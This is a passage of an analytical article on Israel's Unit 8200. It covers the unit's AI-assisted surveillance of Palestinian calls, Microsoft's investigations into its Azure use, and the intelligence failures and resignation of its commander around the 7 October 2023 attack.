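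Three sources said the archive helped to prepare air strikes in Gaza. Before bombing someone in a crowded area, officers would examine calls made by people nearby. The sources did not say whether this led officers to call off strikes or only helped to plan them.

The privacy objection applies even if officers never misuse a recording. Most of the people recorded are suspected of nothing, and they have no practical way to find out what the army holds or correct it. They are also subject to rules that their Israeli neighbours are not. According to the 2016 briefing, Israel did not use its prediction system to look for Jewish attackers, although an Israeli foundation counted 175,000 calls for violence posted online in Hebrew in one year, half of them against Arabs.

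### A language model for spoken Arabic

Listening to 200 million hours of audio would take 100,000 people a full working year, so an archive this large is of limited use without software to search it. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 had trained a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, on intercepted Arabic calls and messages. The unit wanted officers to be able to ask the model questions about people under surveillance. Existing models had learned mostly from formal written Arabic, which differs a good deal from the Arabic people speak on the phone. It was unclear at the time whether the unit had started using the model.

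Such a model could reduce some of the errors of the earlier keyword systems. Because it was trained on thousands of ordinary conversations containing *shahid*, it might not flag a widow's post as a threat. But language models sometimes produce false statements, and an officer who reads only a summary will not notice an invented or mistranslated remark. The model would also make it much easier to search the archive for information about anyone, for any reason.

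### Microsoft's inquiries

In May 2025, after an earlier review of its Israeli contracts, Microsoft (2025) reported that it had found "no evidence to date" that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. The Institute for Human Rights and Business (IHRB) later wrote in *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* that this review had cleared the company partly because "those who knew most told the least".

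After the August report, Microsoft hired a law firm, Covington & Burling, to investigate again. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of the cloud and AI services used by a unit in the ministry. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because it does not open customers' files. His statement is hard to reconcile with the Israeli military's claim in August that Microsoft "is not and has not been working with the IDF" on storing or processing data.

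The cut-off may have changed little for the unit. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, reports that Israeli officials said the unit had expected the move and backed up the data, and that the military had lost no capability. The Guardian's sources said the unit planned to move the archive to Amazon. Berger argues that technology companies may be among the few effective checks on this kind of surveillance, because courts tend to defer to governments on national security. He warns that intelligence services may respond by avoiding suppliers that could cut them off.

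Human rights groups wanted Microsoft to go further. Human Rights Watch's *Microsoft Should Avoid Contributing to Rights Abuses* (2025) called on the company to suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. In Ireland, where Microsoft has its European headquarters, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the data protection regulator. In December, shareholders voted down a proposal for a report on how well the company's human rights checks work, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review* (2026).

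The inquiry ended in June 2026. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft left the September findings unchanged and promised stricter reviews of national security contracts before signing them, closer oversight of employees with foreign security clearances, and a new way for staff to report concerns. Neither Microsoft nor the law firm looked at the stored data, so the inquiry could not establish what the recordings contained or how officers had used them. The summary does not mention that the head of Microsoft Israel had left the month before. *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry* (Davies and Abraham, 2026) reported that investigators had examined whether some employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the army.

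Israel's Justice Ministry warned in 2022 that European laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel, but Unit 8200 went ahead anyway. The defence ministry has since moved much of its cloud work to Amazon and Google, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026). Both companies had agreed to build data centres inside Israel, out of the reach of foreign regulators.

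## The "smart border", the attack of 7 October 2023 and Sariel's resignation

Sariel's third case study applies human-machine teamwork to guarding a border. He starts with the smart home, where software combines different kinds of data about one house, and proposes doing the same for a strip of border. The army would choose a small area to watch closely, which he calls a "spatial cell", such as a place on the far side of the fence or one where people have been behaving suspiciously.

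The plan has five steps. The army first gathers all its records of the area, including history, geography and the faces often seen there. It then installs cameras, drones and devices that register nearby phones. Engineers build a system that joins the different kinds of data, and then train software to flag anything unusual. Finally, a group of analysts works with the software and improves it every day. Sariel suggests testing the idea on one section of border first, and says troops in enemy territory could use a movable version.

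What counts as unusual depends on the software's earlier data. If men on motorcycles practise near the fence every month, the software will learn to treat them as normal, and so will a person watching a screen. An enemy could exploit this by rehearsing in plain view.

Sariel's warning that enemies will try to confuse the software applies to this problem too, although he does not raise it in the case study. He admits that wars differ too much to supply the thousands of relevant examples that machine learning needs. He adds that an army has to be ready to fight on any day, including while it reorganises. The 2006 Lebanon war began while the Israeli military was transforming, with "one foot in the past and one foot in the future". He concludes that an army must keep using its old abilities while it builds new ones.

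### The fence and its sensors

On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters broke out of Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 captive. The French think tank Ifri (2026) puts the first wave at nearly 3,800 commandos, who crossed at more than sixty points at almost the same time. Ynet's *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals* reports 117 breaches. The attackers used pick-up trucks, motorcycles, paragliders and boats, and sent drones to knock out sensors and communications.

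Most of this equipment was not Unit 8200's responsibility. Field observers from the Combat Intelligence Collection Corps watched the border cameras, and the air force was supposed to deal with drones. The army's chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, later reprimanded the air force commander because the force was unprepared for the drones and powered gliders that destroyed critical surveillance systems, according to Ynet's *IDF ousts commanders over Oct. 7*. The army may never have built a smart border in Sariel's sense around Gaza, so the attack tests his idea only indirectly. But his plan would have depended on the same kind of exposed equipment, and he does not say how the system would work if an enemy destroyed that equipment.

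The observers had also noticed unusual movements along the fence before the attack. A military inquiry found that their reports reached the Gaza Division's commanders and its intelligence officer, according to Israel National News. The observers had therefore already done what Sariel wanted the software to do. Software might have flagged the movements sooner or more consistently, but the same officers would still have had to interpret them.

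### What Unit 8200 could hear

Unit 8200 supplies about 80 per cent of the information that Israel's intelligence branches use, according to JNS's *Head of critical IDF intel unit resigns over Oct. 7 failure*. Yet Ynet reported that the unit had stopped listening to Hamas's field operatives "well before the war". This was one of the reasons given for why the army did not hear thousands of men preparing to attack. The camera on the only drone that routinely flew over Gaza was off until 4 a.m. on 7 October.

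Two reports by Israel's Channel 12 suggest the unit also had technical problems. According to one, critical computer systems broke down on 6 October, and technicians repaired them only about 90 minutes before the attack. A former intelligence official told the channel that a working system would very likely have picked up dramatic information. Military censors limited what the channel could publish, so outsiders cannot judge how likely that was. The other report said Sariel had "neglected" a system for warning of attacks.

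The Shin Bet did notice some warning signs. From the evening of 5 October until two hours before the attack, 45 SIM cards gradually came into use in Gaza. According to Michigan Public (2025), the Shin Bet dismissed them at first because a similar number had come into use at the same time a year earlier. At 3:03 a.m. it alerted the other security bodies that the phones, together with other signs, "could point to Hamas offensive activity". It sent a team south, but the team was far too small to stop the attack.

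### Five signs in one night

Military Intelligence and the army's Southern Command received at least five warning signs that night, including the SIM cards and suspicious movements of Hamas's rockets. Officers found a plausible explanation for each, mostly that something similar had happened before, according to Ynet's *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*.

The officers may have been right about each sign and still have underestimated the danger. Suppose each of the five signs appears on one ordinary night in ten. If they are unrelated, all five will appear together by chance only once in 100,000 nights, or about once in 270 years. But a Hamas exercise could produce all of them at once, and if Hamas held such an exercise every year, the combination would be much weaker evidence of an attack. The officers therefore needed to know how often the signs had appeared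 together before. They could have found this out quickly from a joined database of the kind Sariel wanted, which is probably the best argument for his smart border.

The army could also have responded without being sure. A wrong flag from the targets machine can get a family killed, and one in the search for lone attackers can put someone in prison. A false alarm at the border wastes some fuel and sleep, so responding to alarms there can be worthwhile even if most are false. Soldiers who get up for nothing every week will stop taking alarms seriously, but with Israeli villages minutes from the fence, the army had good reason to tolerate many false alarms.

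### The plan that officers did not believe

Fox News reported that the military's Intelligence Directorate had been collecting information since 2018 on a Hamas plan for a large-scale attack, which it considered unfeasible. In August 2021 it obtained a description of an attack on the communities and outposts around Gaza, but did not connect this with the earlier material. According to Channel 12, Unit 8200 obtained a detailed document in April 2022 and never passed it to the chief of staff. The military called the plan "Jericho Wall".

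At least some senior officers outside intelligence took the plan seriously. At a General Staff meeting on 27 July 2022, Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations for a war based on the plan, but nothing was done, according to Ynet. By October 2023 Finkelman led Southern Command, which was responsible for the Gaza border.

The clearest warning came from inside Unit 8200. A warrant officer known as V., who had specialised in Hamas for years, compared intelligence collected over a long period with what Hamas was doing. She concluded that it was preparing an attack on several fronts, far larger than the army expected. In an email on 6 July 2023 with the subject line "Death in a Kibbutz, at Any Cost", she described an exercise that two companies of the Nukhba, Hamas's commando force, had held in late May. The men practised shooting down aircraft and seizing a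 mock kibbutz, where they raised their flag over the synagogue. They also rehearsed an assault on an army base, with orders to kill everyone there, according to Kempinski (2026), in *IDF honors Unit 8200 officer who warned before Oct. 7*.

In another email, quoted by the American research institute IDA, V. told the Gaza Division's intelligence officer and others that Hamas already had forces trained for "Jericho Wall". "It is no longer a plan only on paper," she wrote. According to the Israeli news site Walla, the intelligence officer rejected the idea of such a raid despite the warnings he received. On 19 September the unit produced a dossier warning that Hamas was training for a large-scale invasion, but senior intelligence officials largely dismissed the dossier.

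In November 2025 a committee of former senior officers under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, finished reviewing 25 of the military's own investigations. It concluded that the surprise "did not result from a lack of intelligence", Israel National News reported. The army already had high-quality information that could have led to an alert if officers had analysed it professionally. The committee listed six main causes, including a mistaken idea of the threat from Hamas, the neglect of "Jericho Wall" and poor decisions on the night itself, but did not list technology.

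### Did the unit trust technology too much?

Even so, critics have argued that Sariel's enthusiasm for technology helped cause the failure. Israel National News reported that by the time he resigned, people in the defence establishment were saying that Unit 8200 had pursued technology at the expense of human intelligence. Davies (2024), in *Head of Israeli spy agency Unit 8200 resigns over 7 October failings*, mentioned accusations of "technological hubris" and of neglecting older methods. The Washington Post took up the criticism in an investigation that December. Critics mainly complain that the unit came to value engineers over people who knew Arabic and had studied Hamas for years.

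The best support for this view comes from Roni Numa, a retired general whom Zamir appointed to investigate the handling of "Jericho Wall". Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) quotes Numa as saying he was "very shocked" to learn that serious people in the units had thought speech-to-text software could replace the soldiers who listened to Arabic. He said they had wanted a machine to translate the words in place of someone who understood the language and culture and could interpret what he heard.

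Sariel had written much the same thing in his book, saying that speech-to-text software "can replace audio-lingual analysts", though he expected that armies would still need some of them in five years. Numa did not name Unit 8200 or Sariel, say how many listeners the units had replaced, or identify a conversation about the attack that a machine had garbled. His remarks show what some officers believed, but not that this belief led them to miss the attack.

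The decision to stop listening to Hamas's field operatives could matter more. If the unit did this to free people and money for its new systems, Sariel ignored his own advice to keep old abilities working during a transformation. But the unit stopped listening "well before the war", which could mean before Sariel took command in February 2021, and it might have stopped because it was short of staff or believed the conversations were not worth hearing.

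The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists "overreliance on technological surveillance" among the findings the military published in February 2025. This phrase could well refer to the cameras and sensors on the fence, which have little to do with how Unit 8200 analysed conversations.

### The case for a shared mistake

Defenders of the unit can point out that it had obtained the plan, knew about the exercise and had an analyst who understood both. V. was the kind of expert the critics say the unit undervalued, and people rather than software rejected her conclusion. The belief that the plan was unrealistic also went back to 2018, about three years before Sariel took command. Numa himself said the army had failed to understand Hamas's plans for nearly a decade.

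The Shin Bet, a separate agency that Sariel did not run, saw the same SIM cards and at first dismissed them too. This suggests that the mistake could have happened without Sariel's programme, though the agencies shared information and assumptions, so their errors were not independent.

Critics can reasonably answer that an expert can be present and still have too little influence, and that a unit that promoted people for building software might not have pushed V.'s warning hard enough. According to Fox News, Hamas's exercises changed Unit 8200's view of the threat, but the unit allegedly did not tell senior leaders. If so, the unit was partly to blame even for the failure to act on what it knew.

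If technology was the main cause, investigators should find warnings that the unit recorded but nobody read, or that software mistranslated. If the belief about Hamas was the main cause, they should find warnings that people read, understood and rejected. Most of the public evidence from before October 2023 is of rejected warnings. The night before the attack is harder to judge because, if nobody was listening to the field operatives, there may have been warnings that no officer had the chance to reject.

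Staffing records could show whether the number of Arabic listeners working on Gaza fell after February 2021, and whether engineers replaced them. The order to stop monitoring the field operatives would show who gave it, when and why. Sariel has said that a 148-page report sets out the unit's mistakes, and it may contain some of this information.

Investigators have been slow to settle the matter. Fabian reported in late 2025, in *Ex-general to lead probe into IDF’s handling of intel*, that Numa's team had two months to present its conclusions, but the following July Numa said the investigation was still under way. An interim order held up audits by the Office of the State Comptroller (2025) until that autumn. Helm (2026) reports in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* that Israel still had no state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary of the attack,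 and that critics of the government warned that evidence might disappear.

### The resignation letter

Sariel announced on 12 September 2024 that he would step down, after resisting for months. In 2023 he reportedly refused to accept any blame, saying that his unit had supplied all the necessary intelligence. Channel 12 reported in July 2024 that he thought resigning would be "cowardice".

His four-page letter to the unit was much more contrite. He wrote that at 6:29 a.m. on 7 October he had not fulfilled his mission, and that responsibility for the unit's part in the failure "falls squarely on me". He said he had not made it clear enough that two divisions of Nukhba commandos were stationed minutes from Israeli communities, and that this left the army very little room for error. The army, he wrote, should not have relied on signals intelligence to be ready for an attack, or counted on a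 "golden" report arriving at the last moment.

Sariel also defended what the unit had collected. Fabian's *‘I did not fulfill my mission’* reports that Sariel wrote that the unit had produced detailed reports on Hamas's attack plan in the years, months, days and hours beforehand. He wrote that these reports had failed to shatter basic assumptions "either within the unit or among our partners", and he conceded that the unit had not discovered when the attack would come. Israel Hayom's *Unit 8200 commander announces resignation, concedes intel lapses* quotes him as saying that the unit had distributed its information to other agencies. That could be true even if, as Channel 12 claimed, the most important document never reached the chief of staff.

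Sariel took personal responsibility for Unit 8200 but said others shared the blame for the wider failure. "We all failed as a political and operational system," he wrote, because nobody had connected the dots. He did not blame AI or the unit's shift towards technology in any of the passages that newspapers quoted. The closest he came was the warning against depending on signals intelligence, which would apply equally to a unit full of Arabic speakers listening to intercepts.

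### After the resignation

Sariel was blunter in a speech to about 600 commanders in early 2025, two weeks before his replacement was due to take over. He again asked for forgiveness, but called the attack the result of "a disease that spread through the military" and complained that the army's inquiry had not examined how the disease spread. Yehoshua reports in *October 7 was not an accident* that Sariel also accused senior commanders of leaving lower ranks to take the blame.

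He argued that the army could have prevented the disaster even without a warning. Hamas's leader, Yahya Sinwar, had identified two things that would have made him call off the attack, Israeli tanks at the border and drones in the air. Sariel said the army had seen the SIM cards and could have sent tanks and drones that night. "We believed the land barrier and intelligence units alone would secure us," he said. Nobody can be sure that Sinwar would have backed down. The argument is also convenient for an intelligence officer, since it moves attention from the missing warning to the missing response. Still, it fits the fact that a false alarm would have done little harm.

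On 23 November 2025, after the Turgeman committee reported, Zamir removed several senior officers, including Sariel, from service or from the reserves. Sariel missed the meeting, citing scheduling constraints, so Zamir dismissed him from reserve duty by phone. Sariel replied that he had already taken responsibility and had not planned to continue in the reserves. ch10.co.il's *Zamir's sanctions against senior IDF officials* gives the official reason for his dismissal as his command responsibility as head of Unit 8200 and mentions no specific decision about technology.

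The new leadership's stated priority is better analysis. The Turgeman committee recommended further reforms in the Intelligence Directorate, above all in early warning, and Zamir called for stronger "professional processes" there. In October 2026 he gave V. an award at a conference on the lessons of the attack and told commanders not to allow "people-pleasing discourse, intellectual tyranny, or the suppression of critical thinking". None of this requires the unit to use less AI, and the language model for spoken Arabic, which came to light in March 2025, suggests that the unit kept investing in AI after the attack.

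Sariel founded an AI company, Alma Labs, which was registered in February 2026 and has sought work from Israeli government agencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *EX-8200 CHIEF*. In August, Arutz Sheva (2026) reported that he had joined the management of the start-up Decart. Eyal Eshel, whose daughter Roni was one of the border observers killed on 7 October, asked why nobody was boycotting Sariel.
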